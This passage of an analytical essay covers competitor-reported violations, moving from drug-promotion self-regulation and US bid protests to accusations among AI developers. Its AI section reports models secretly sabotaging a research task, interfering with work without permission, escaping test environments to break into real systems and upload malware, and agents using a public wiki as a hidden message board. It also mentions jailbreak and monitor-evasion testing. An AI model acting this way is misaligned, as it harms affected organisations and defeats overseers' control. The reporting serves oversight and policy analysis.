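*Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* (Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari, 2016) examined 74 cases from 2003 to 2012 in which the PMCPA found that a company had promoted a drug for a use outside its licence. Rivals brought 42 of these cases, or 57%, more than twice their share of all complaints at about the same time. Either their complaints were more likely to succeed than other people's, or they were especially alert to this offence, which can take customers directly from a competitor whose drug is licensed for that use. The study can't show which, because it didn't include complaints that failed.

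### What a rival can't see

Nearly all of these 74 cases concerned marketing to doctors, nearly all of it in print. Only two involved practices inside a company, such as instructions to sales staff. Vilhelmsson and colleagues compared the 74 cases with 41 complaints about the same type of offence by whistleblowers in the United States, most of whom were company insiders. Of those complaints, 37 (90%) described internal practices.

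The marketing of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal led to cases in both the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2007, the PMCPA ruled against an advertisement that implied the drug was suitable for young people by showing a lone female figure in a playground with the words "Prescribe early". The charge was £2,500. In the United States, the government alleged that the manufacturer had made sales to children and adolescents a business goal and paid doctors speaking fees to influence what they prescribed. The company settled in 2013 for $2.2 billion, which also covered other uses of the drug.

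A competitor could have found the British advertisement in a medical journal, but it couldn't have found the sales plan. So a system that relies on rivals to report each other will be best at catching public violations. These may be less serious than the hidden ones, and a company that expects its rivals to be watching can hide its misconduct from them.

### Protests by losing bidders

A company that loses a US federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and is independent of the agency that awarded the contract. The filing fee is only a few hundred dollars, so most of the cost is lawyers' fees. GAO doesn't fine companies whose protests fail.

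A protest can benefit the company that files it even if it fails. If the protest is filed promptly, the agency usually has to put the new contract on hold until GAO decides, which the law requires it to do within 100 days. A company that already supplies the agency may keep supplying it in the meantime. In the earlier formula, this is a gain from the investigation itself, which drug companies mostly don't get, and no fine offsets it.

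Bid protests also differ from the accusations in the models because the protesting company accuses the agency, not the winning company, of breaking the rules. The winner can lose the contract without having done anything wrong. The figures are therefore better evidence of how well companies spot officials' mistakes than of how well they spot each other's violations.

Companies filed 1,688 bid protests with the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in the 2025 fiscal year, according to figures from GAO's annual reports collected by the law firm Fox Rothschild. GAO decided 380 protests on their merits and upheld 53 of them, or 14%. That figure understates how often protesters got relief, because agencies often back down without waiting for a ruling. Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025) explains that GAO's "effectiveness rate", which was 52%, includes those cases. GAO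 closed 1,737 cases that year, so for each protest it upheld, agencies gave way in about 16 others.

The 14% is low partly because agencies have the most reason to concede when a protest is strong, so GAO never rules on many of the best cases. The 52% is probably too high. An agency may concede just to get a contract moving again, and relief may be only a new review of the bids, which the same company can win again.

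The success rate can also change a lot from year to year. It was 31% in 2023 and between 13% and 16% in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* attributes the unusually large number of protests in 2023 to a single large procurement. If many losing bidders make the same complaint about one decision, GAO may uphold many protests because of a single mistake.

GAO received 39% fewer protests in 2025 than in 2016. Covington's *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) suggests that the latest fall happened because the government awarded far fewer contracts, so companies may not have become less willing to protest. SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* notes that GAO's figures also leave out the many protests that companies take to the Court of Federal Claims instead.

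### Paying a rival to drop a protest

About 500 of the cases GAO closed in 2025 ended without a ruling or any relief, because GAO dismissed them or the company withdrew. A company may withdraw because it realises its case is weak or because the winner has paid it to do so, and the two would look the same in the figures.

Such a deal works like a payment for silence about a violation. Suppose that a protest would give Birch a 25% chance of taking over Alder's $1 million contract and would cost each firm $50,000 in lawyers' fees. On average, the protest is worth $200,000 to Birch and costs Alder $300,000, so both firms gain if Alder pays Birch an amount between these to drop it. The city's decision then stands, and the city never finds out whether it was wrong.

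Such payments would also affect the bidding. If both firms expect the winner to pay the loser $250,000, winning is worth $750,000 and losing is worth $250,000. The difference between winning and losing falls from $1 million to $500,000, so both firms have less reason to offer the city a low price. The payments might also attract firms that have no hope of winning but can threaten a plausible protest.

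Private settlements are not always harmful. When a drug company withdraws a misleading advertisement after talks with a rival, doctors stop seeing it sooner than if the case had gone to a ruling. The danger is greater when the accused pays for silence and changes nothing else. An inspector can discourage such payments by continuing to look into a complaint after the accuser has withdrawn it, since the accused would then gain very little by paying.

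### What an upheld rate measures

The share of complaints that an inspector upholds depends heavily on what counts as a complaint. In 2025, GAO upheld 53 protests, which were 14% of those it ruled on but only 3% of the cases it closed. In the UK, the PMCPA found a breach in 58% of the cases it received in 2024 but in only 35% of the individual matters, because a case counts as a breach if the company was wrong on at least one matter.

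Even a well-defined upheld rate covers only the complaints that people chose to make. Imagine two industries with 100 violations each. In the first, companies complain only when they are almost certain, and the inspector upholds nine of ten complaints. In the second, companies complain more freely, and the inspector upholds 30 of 50. The first industry's upheld rate is higher, at 90% against 60%, but 91 of its violations go unreported, compared with 70 in the second. However, the second industry puts 20 innocent companies through an investigation, compared with one in the first, so which system is better depends on how much harm an investigation does.

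*Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* describes a Canadian code that drew six complaints between 2012 and 2018. Five came from competitors, and none of the six succeeded. With so few complaints, the rate is hard to interpret. Canadian drug companies may have been unusually well behaved, their rivals may have complained about the wrong things, or the people judging the complaints may have been lenient.

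Independent checks give a better estimate of what rivals miss. In Sweden, drug companies must send much of their advertising to an examiner appointed by the industry. Between 2004 and 2012, the examiner's own checks led to 430 of the 916 cases there, while companies brought 255. The checks also led to 44 of the 101 cases involving serious violations. The PMCPA is supposed to carry out checks too, but these led to only two of its 933 cases.

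Rivals brought 28% of complaints in Sweden and 26% in the UK. The Swedish results therefore suggest that British rivals left a good deal of visible misconduct unreported, although some Swedish companies might have complained if the examiner hadn't acted first.

Mulinari, Pashley and Ozieranski (2024), in *Patterns of company misconduct, recidivism, and complaint resolution delays*, compared data from 30 self-regulatory bodies in Europe and concluded that Britain's was better than most at identifying possible breaches. They took this as a sign that a lot of misconduct elsewhere goes undetected or unreported.

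### Rules, evidence and speed

In both systems, rivals complain about breaches of rules that a third party can check. The panel can compare an advertisement with the terms of the drug's licence or with the study it cites, and GAO can compare an agency's decision with the criteria the agency announced in advance. More than half of the PMCPA's findings of breach between 2004 and 2012 concerned the accuracy and fairness of information, claims and comparisons. Such cases can require expert judgement, but the panel can examine the disputed text directly.

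Rivals can also get the evidence lawfully. Drug companies can collect each other's advertisements, and GAO can let a protester's outside lawyers read confidential parts of the agency's file, which they may not show to their client. When a complaint includes such evidence, the accuser's motive hardly matters, because an inspector can read the advertisement instead of estimating how often companies in the accuser's position tell the truth.

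Fast rulings are harder to maintain. In 2015, a drug company that complained at the start of a rival's year-long misleading campaign could expect a ruling in about ten weeks, with most of the campaign still to run. At the 2024 average of 52 weeks, the ruling would arrive as the campaign ended, too late to do more than embarrass the rival. Delay does less harm to companies that protest to GAO because the contract is usually on hold while they wait, but the hold also gives an existing supplier a reason to protest without a good case.

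## What AI developers can know about each other and gain by accusing

British drug companies could read each other's advertisements but not each other's sales plans, so they reported public breaches and missed hidden ones. AI developers face a similar limit. A developer can ask a rival's public model thousands of questions but can't see how the rival trains and supervises models before release, when many safety commitments apply.

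AI developers are more like the drug companies than the athletes in the doping scheme, because a developer can collect direct evidence of some violations without having committed any. Among the athletes, only someone who had also doped could be certain that the winner had.

### What one developer can see of another

| Source of information | What a rival can learn from it | How an inspector could check |
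|---|---|---|
| Public models | How a released model behaves and whether its safeguards hold | Repeat the tests |
| Policies, safety reports and incident disclosures | What the developer promised and what it admits | Read the documents |
| Traffic on the rival's own service | Whether the developer's staff seem to be misusing it | Examine the accuser's records |
| Staff who change companies | Internal conduct up to the day they left | Get access to the developer |
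| Internal training, testing and monitoring | Very little | Get access to the developer |

Public models are the easiest to check. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on 16 June 2026. By 8 July, CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, had assessed the model and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. If a rival had reported the same weakness, CAISI could have confirmed it in about three weeks.

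A public model doesn't reveal everything its developer does to make it safe. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that companies keep some safeguards secret and that different techniques can work equally well. A rival that finds no sign of a safeguard may not have recognised it.

Companies can be surprisingly frank in the documents they publish. The Next Web based *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* on one of Anthropic's own risk reports. But companies choose what to disclose. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about its agents using the site as a message board.

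New employees may know what their former employer did in private. But confidentiality agreements can stop them from sharing what they know, and it soon goes out of date.

Even invited experts need time and access to find weaknesses inside a company. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (METR, 2026). Anthropic provided substantial access and made employees available for questions. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. A competitor without that access could only have guessed at these vulnerabilities.

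### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested two of Anthropic's Claude models through the same interface customers use.

OpenAI reported that the Claude models were slightly better than its own at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. It found that the Claude models were worse than its reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, and that they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that general chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse.

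OpenAI was therefore much fairer to its rival than the students who counted each other's envelopes were to theirs. But it knew that Anthropic was about to publish a report on OpenAI's models, and no prize depended on the results. OpenAI said it wanted to see what kinds of worrying behaviour the models might attempt, and neither company was looking for violations. OpenAI also warned that the comparisons were inexact because each company knew its own models better.

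Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic were not especially friendly. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new models. Cutting off a rival's access can also make it harder for that rival to run unwelcome tests.

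Anthropic researchers have since tested rivals' models without a reciprocal arrangement. With co-authors from other organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, they placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory and gave them a research task that a model might object to. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. A model from the Chinese company Moonshot acted covertly once, and the other ten never did.

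Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, even though this one looks bad for Google. They developed the scenario by repeatedly testing versions of it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of Anthropic's own. Other models might fail just as badly in scenarios designed around them. The tests also revealed problems with Claude Opus 4.6, which interfered with the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, although it told the research team each time.

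A developer can make a rival's model look worse than its own by searching harder for failures. Suppose two equally safe models each fail badly in 2% of scenarios. A developer that tries ten scenarios on its own model has an 18% chance of seeing a failure. If it tries 100 on its rival's model, the chance is 87%. Every failure it reports will be real, and an inspector who repeats the test will confirm it, but the comparison will still be misleading. An inspector should ask how many scenarios the accuser tried and run the same ones on the accuser's model.

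### Accusations of copying

The most detailed accusations concern distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June 2026 letter to US senators, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

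| Accused company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main evidence or details given |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and records that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Account data, and timing that matched the company's product plans |
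| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 fake accounts between April and June |

Anthropic is both a competitor and the alleged victim here. The rule comes from its own terms of service, which bind its customers, whereas a shared safety commitment binds every developer that signs it. Anthropic also holds the evidence, so an inspector would need its account records to check the claim.

A court could have examined those records and let the accused companies challenge them. But a Chinese specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

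Account records can show who was asking Claude questions, but they are much weaker evidence of how much the answers improved the accused companies' models. Anthropic claims that those companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but confirming that would require evidence from inside the companies.

Three US agencies have since supported the accusations. Their September 2026 advisory named six Chinese companies, including all four in the table, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies described companies sending requests through unofficial resellers and automatically switching routes when a provider blocked them. The advisory strongly corroborates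 the accusations if the agencies had their own evidence, but it adds little if they relied mainly on what the American companies told them.

China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In the state-run Global Times, Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back China's progress (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

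Anthropic has a motive to make accusations, since it used the February one to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which would also slow its Chinese competitors. Anthropic says that it has consistently supported those restrictions, and that it published its findings so that everyone with a stake in the outcome could see the evidence. The motive is a good reason to ask for the account records, but it doesn't refute them. The argument that distillation is common doesn't refute them either, because Anthropic's main complaint is about fake accounts and access from places where it doesn't sell Claude.

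OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot than it could have been. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, a senior White House official accused the company of distilling one of Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said only that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had also used OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

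At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). A company that made accusations whenever convenient would probably have joined in at once. The delay suggests that OpenAI was waiting for evidence, although it could also have been waiting for a better moment.

Developers also warn the public that rivals' products are dangerous. Brockman and Anthropic both warned about the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that these warnings may overstate the threat, since US and UK government testers had found that Kimi K3 could not achieve the most severe type of attack on any of 41 tasks. The best proprietary models, with their safeguards off, achieved it about 20 times on average. But Kimi K3 is another company's model, so these results don't show that the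 warnings about GLM-5.3 were wrong.

### A disclosure that exposed a rival's incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

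Because of a misunderstanding with an outside company that helped run the tests, Anthropic had wrongly told the model in each case that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In one incident, Claude uploaded malicious software to a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on.

No competitor could have reported these incidents, because Anthropic itself didn't know about them. In a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months and that the company started its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later searched far more widely, and notes that a legal duty to report an incident begins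 only when the company knows about it.

OpenAI's admission thus uncovered violations that an accusation could not have. Anthropic learned from the admission what kind of fault to look for, and had the records needed to find it.

Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed four differences between the two companies' incidents, most of which made Anthropic look better. For example, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape, while Claude used a connection that somebody had left open. Anthropic also judged its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values.

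The list leaves out how long each company took to notice. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cites public reports that OpenAI took roughly a week to connect the attack to its tests, by which time the victim had contacted the FBI. Anthropic took about three months, and its victims hadn't noticed. Anthropic gives the April date elsewhere in the same post, so a careful reader can make the comparison. But an inspector who relied on the comparisons a developer chose would get a one-sided picture, even if every fact was correct.

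### An allegation based on published documents

One of the clearest allegations that an AI developer broke a safety rule came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In September 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had violated California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) at least three times, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The act requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and follow them.

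OpenAI had published such a policy in May, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It then released the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, a separate policy that it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. The Midas Project objected that that framework doesn't cover loss of control.

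Anyone can read the policy and the reports released with the models, so the Midas Project's motive for accusing OpenAI hardly affects the evidence. The remaining dispute is over whether the law required OpenAI to publish the tiers and whether the other assessment was good enough, and a court or regulator can decide both questions without knowing anything about the accuser.

A competitor could have written the same complaint. The competitor would have gained little directly from the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, and might have attracted similar scrutiny of its own promises. An outside analysis, summarised by gentic.news, accused Anthropic of breaking its own publication rules when it gave selected companies early access to a model. That case is less clear because it depends on whether limited access counts as a public release.

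### What an accuser could gain

An accusation can help a developer by delaying a rival's next model or making customers nervous about the current one. A bank choosing between two similar models might reasonably avoid the one under investigation. Governments can do more damage than customers can. After the White House accused Moonshot, the United States threatened investigations and sanctions. Because only a few developers are near the front, each would get a large share of the benefit from a leading rival's trouble.

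Some safety policies create another possible benefit of accusing a rival. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 considered competitors' models when they assessed risk. This approach could let a company weaken its own safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones.

Anthropic's policy at the time said that the company might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. OpenAI's policy was stricter, requiring the company to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep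 its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

These policies can change quickly. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a clause that made its commitments depend on what other organisations did. It removed the clause in September but kept some weaker references to competitors. An inspector therefore needs to check the version in force when the accuser reported.

The effect on accusations depends on whether the rival's violation has to be confirmed first. In the earlier example, Birch gained $20,000 from an investigation and a further $100,000 if the inspector confirmed the violation, and it paid an $80,000 penalty for a refuted report. It accused Alder if it was at least 33% sure. Suppose Birch could also save $30,000 on safeguards:

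- If Birch can relax its safeguards as soon as it accuses Alder, the threshold falls to 17%.
- If it has to wait until the inspector confirms the violation, the threshold falls only to 29%.

If the saving were $60,000 and Birch didn't have to wait, it would accuse Alder on the slightest suspicion. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation is therefore an important protection, though it would be stronger if somebody other than OpenAI did the confirming.

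The companies' argument for these clauses is reasonable but limited. If terrorists can already get help from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on a similar one may not stop them. Williams and colleagues reply that the terrorists may not know about the unprotected model or may find it harder to use. The argument is even weaker for accidents, since bad medical advice does more harm when more people receive it.

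They also warn that companies may underestimate their competitors' safeguards because of bias or commercial pressure. A developer could therefore sincerely but wrongly accuse a rival and relax its own safeguards. Other developers might then relax theirs too, so a mistake about one company could lower standards throughout the industry. But a company that weakens its safeguards could lose public trust and face lawsuits, which gives it some reason to be careful.

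### Why developers may keep quiet

None of the cases above involved one leading American developer reporting another to an inspector for breaking a safety rule. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly accused mostly Chinese companies, which have fewer ways to retaliate. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, for example, so it has no Chinese sales to lose.

American developers have more reason to fear counter-accusations from each other. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models within ten days of each other. Nolan (2026) reported that both then paused some training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several. If either had publicly attacked the other's safety record that summer, its rival could have responded by citing the accuser's own break-ins.

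Investors and suppliers may discourage accusations too. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google has invested in Anthropic while competing with it. An investor in two developers could lose more from a scandal at one than it gained at the other. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to use computing capacity from SpaceX, whose AI division makes competing models, so it would be taking a risk if it reported SpaceX.

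A scandal can also hurt every developer. When Anthropic disclosed its incidents, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the incidents would probably add to a debate about AI security that had already prompted the White House to intervene. A report meant to slow one company could lead to rules that slow all of them, including the company that made the report.

These are reasons to expect silence, but they don't prove that developers are protecting each other. A developer usually can't see what its rivals do in private, so it may have nothing to report. Silence is hardest to excuse when a rival breaks a published promise, because developers can compare the rival's policy with its reports as easily as the Midas Project did.

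## Setting the terms for reports between AI developers

In December 2026, an AI developer that knew a rival had broken a safety commitment could complain to several authorities, but none of them had a channel designed for competitors. The economic models suggest seven conditions that would make such reports informative:

1. The rule is precise enough for an outsider to check.
2. An inspector can look inside the accused company.
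3. The accuser receives a reward only if the inspector confirms the report.
4. The accuser pays a penalty if the inspector refutes it.
5. The inspector keeps the check confidential until it is finished.
6. The accuser has protection from retaliation.
7. An accuser that committed the same breach gets leniency.

A clear rule and an inspector who can look inside the company need to be in place before rewards and penalties for reports. If either is missing, nobody can tell a true report from a false one.

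### A worked example

Suppose that two AI developers are competing for the same customers, and one is thinking of reporting that the other skipped an agreed safety test. A public investigation would be worth $10 million to the accuser whatever it found, because some customers would avoid the accused company in the meantime. A confirmed violation would be worth another $20 million, and a refuted report would cost the accuser $5 million. In the earlier notation, *H* is 10, *G* is 20 and *F* is 5. The developer reports its rival if it thinks the probability of a violation is above

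(*F* + *C* − *H*)/(*G* + *F*)

where *C* is the cost of retaliation.

| Terms of the channel | *H* | *G* | *F* | *C* | How sure the accuser must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public investigation | 10 | 20 | 5 | 0 | Always accuses |
| Confidential check | 1 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 16% |
| Confidential check, and accusing frees the accuser from its own commitment | 7 | 20 | 5 | 0 | Always accuses |
| Confidential check, and only a confirmed violation frees the accuser | 1 | 26 | 5 | 0 | 13% |
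| Confidential check, with retaliation | 1 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 76% |

With a public investigation, the developer gains $5 million even when it is wrong and pays the penalty, so it accuses its rival without any evidence. A confidential check cuts the gain from the investigation itself to $1 million, so the developer accuses only if the accusation has at least a 16% chance of being true. To reach the same threshold with a public investigation, the inspector would have to raise the penalty for a wrong accusation from $5 million to nearly $16 million.

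If one developer in ten breaks the rule, a threshold of 16% requires evidence that is about 1.7 times as likely when the rival is guilty as when it is innocent. Even a fairly weak clue is enough, but a developer with no clue stays silent. Retaliation raises the threshold to 76%, which requires evidence more than 28 times as likely when the rival is guilty. Few developers will have evidence that strong about a rival's private conduct, so there would be almost no reports.

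The third and fourth rows apply to a developer whose safety policy lets it drop a commitment if a rival breaks the rule. Keeping the commitment costs $6 million. Waiting for a confirmed violation stops the developer from accusing without evidence, but only because the commitment is fairly cheap. If it cost more than $15 million, the threshold would fall below 10%, and the developer would accuse a rival it knew nothing about.

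Commitments to slow down could cost far more than that, and they lose most of their value if some developers drop out. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if all three race. A common limit on research cuts that chance to 6%, but if only one developer keeps to the limit, the chance is 57%. These figures don't predict the real risk, but they suggest how much damage a false accusation could do if it released two of the three developers from the limit. It would be safer to keep the accuser bound by the limit and make the violator comply.

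### A limit that a rival cannot see

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman suggested a measure called perplexity, but didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rule.

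Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures and argued for using perplexity to compare developers. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress.

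Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code, among other things. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would therefore encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

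The example also shows why a perplexity limit would be a poor subject for reports between rivals. A competitor that noticed how much better o3 was than GPT-4o might have wrongly accused OpenAI of crossing the limit. Rivals would have almost nothing to report, because measuring perplexity requires the raw model from the first stage of training, which developers usually keep private. The limit could still be precise enough for an inspector with access, who could measure perplexity by running every developer's raw model on the same secret collection of text.

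As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a particular milestone. Whether a company has reached that milestone is partly a matter of judgement. In the envelope experiment, students were more willing to mark rivals down unfairly on quality than on quantity, so accusations about the milestone would probably be less reliable than accusations about the number.

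Rivals can more easily check compliance with rules about public acts, such as publishing the results of a named test before releasing a model, because anyone can see whether the results are there. But a rule can be easy to check yet achieve little. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if an inspector can confirm that a model scores below a set level on a risk test, someone still has to judge whether that makes it safe enough. Developers that want reports from each other may need two kinds of rule, one for the internal conduct that matters most and one for the public evidence that conduct should leave.

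### Who can inspect an AI developer

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls to monitor models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

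In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, said the companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January.

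None of the four layers covers reports about another company. A developer could write to its rival's auditor, but the rival hires that auditor, and the auditor reports its findings to the rival's board. If each company writes its own internal standards, a competitor may not know which rule to accuse it of breaking. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings could produce common rules that would be easier to enforce.

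Other authorities have more power over the companies, but their channels have gaps too.

| Arrangement | Can a rival report a violation? | How an inspector gets evidence | What a violator risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | It provides no channel | Through an auditor the company hires | No set penalty |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Yes, by writing to the agency | By demanding documents and testimony | Depends on what the agency finds |
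| California's SB 53 | Yes, but the channel covers only critical safety incidents | From reports, and through the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Possibly, if it counts as a "downstream provider" | By demanding documents and testing models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents, so a developer can use it to report a rival. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. One example is a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Skipping a promised test is not in itself an incident, so a rival would have to take that complaint to the attorney general, who enforces the rest of the law.

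The EU's AI Act provides two ways to complain about an AI developer. Article 85 lets any person or company complain to the national authorities that supervise AI products. Article 89 lets downstream providers, companies whose products contain an AI model, complain to the EU's AI Office about breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. This right seems to be meant for the accused company's customers, but a rival developer may also qualify because the definition includes companies that build products on their own models. Complainants under Article 89 have to describe the facts and name the provisions they say the accused has broken, which should discourage the vaguest accusations.

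The FTC, which has authority over unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks. In September, its chair was preparing demands that would compel executives to hand over documents and testify, according to press reports cited in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Walker, 2026). If a company advertised a safety practice it had abandoned, the FTC might treat this as deception, and could use a competitor's report to decide which documents to ask for.

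Independent evaluators can have better technical access but less freedom to say what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it.

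This arrangement would suit an inspection prompted by a rival's report. The accuser needs to know whether the inspector confirmed the violation but doesn't need to see the evidence. If accusers could learn a competitor's secrets from the evidence, they would have another reason to accuse innocent rivals.

### Rewards and penalties

Unless the inspector pays for confirmed reports, a competitor gains from a confirmed report only if its rival faces consequences for the violation. The accord sets no penalties, and Gan notes that it doesn't require companies to publish audit results. If a confirmed violation led only to a private reprimand, it might be worth $2 million to the accuser instead of $20 million. With a confidential check and a $5 million penalty for a refuted report, the threshold would then rise from 16% to 57%. A pact that is lenient with violators therefore discourages reports about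 them, even if it fully protects accusers.

None of the four arrangements sets a specific penalty for a competitor whose report turns out to be wrong. The accord's signatories could add one by each paying a deposit to an independent body, which would keep part of a signatory's deposit if its report were refuted. The British drug industry's charge of £5,000 per allegation shows that competitors will accept such a rule, although an AI developer would barely notice a charge that small.

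The right penalty also depends on how good the inspector's access is. If checks find only half of all violations, the developer in the example has to be 32% sure instead of 16% before it reports its rival. An inspector with poor access should therefore start with a small penalty for refuted reports and raise it as the checks improve.

### Keeping the check confidential

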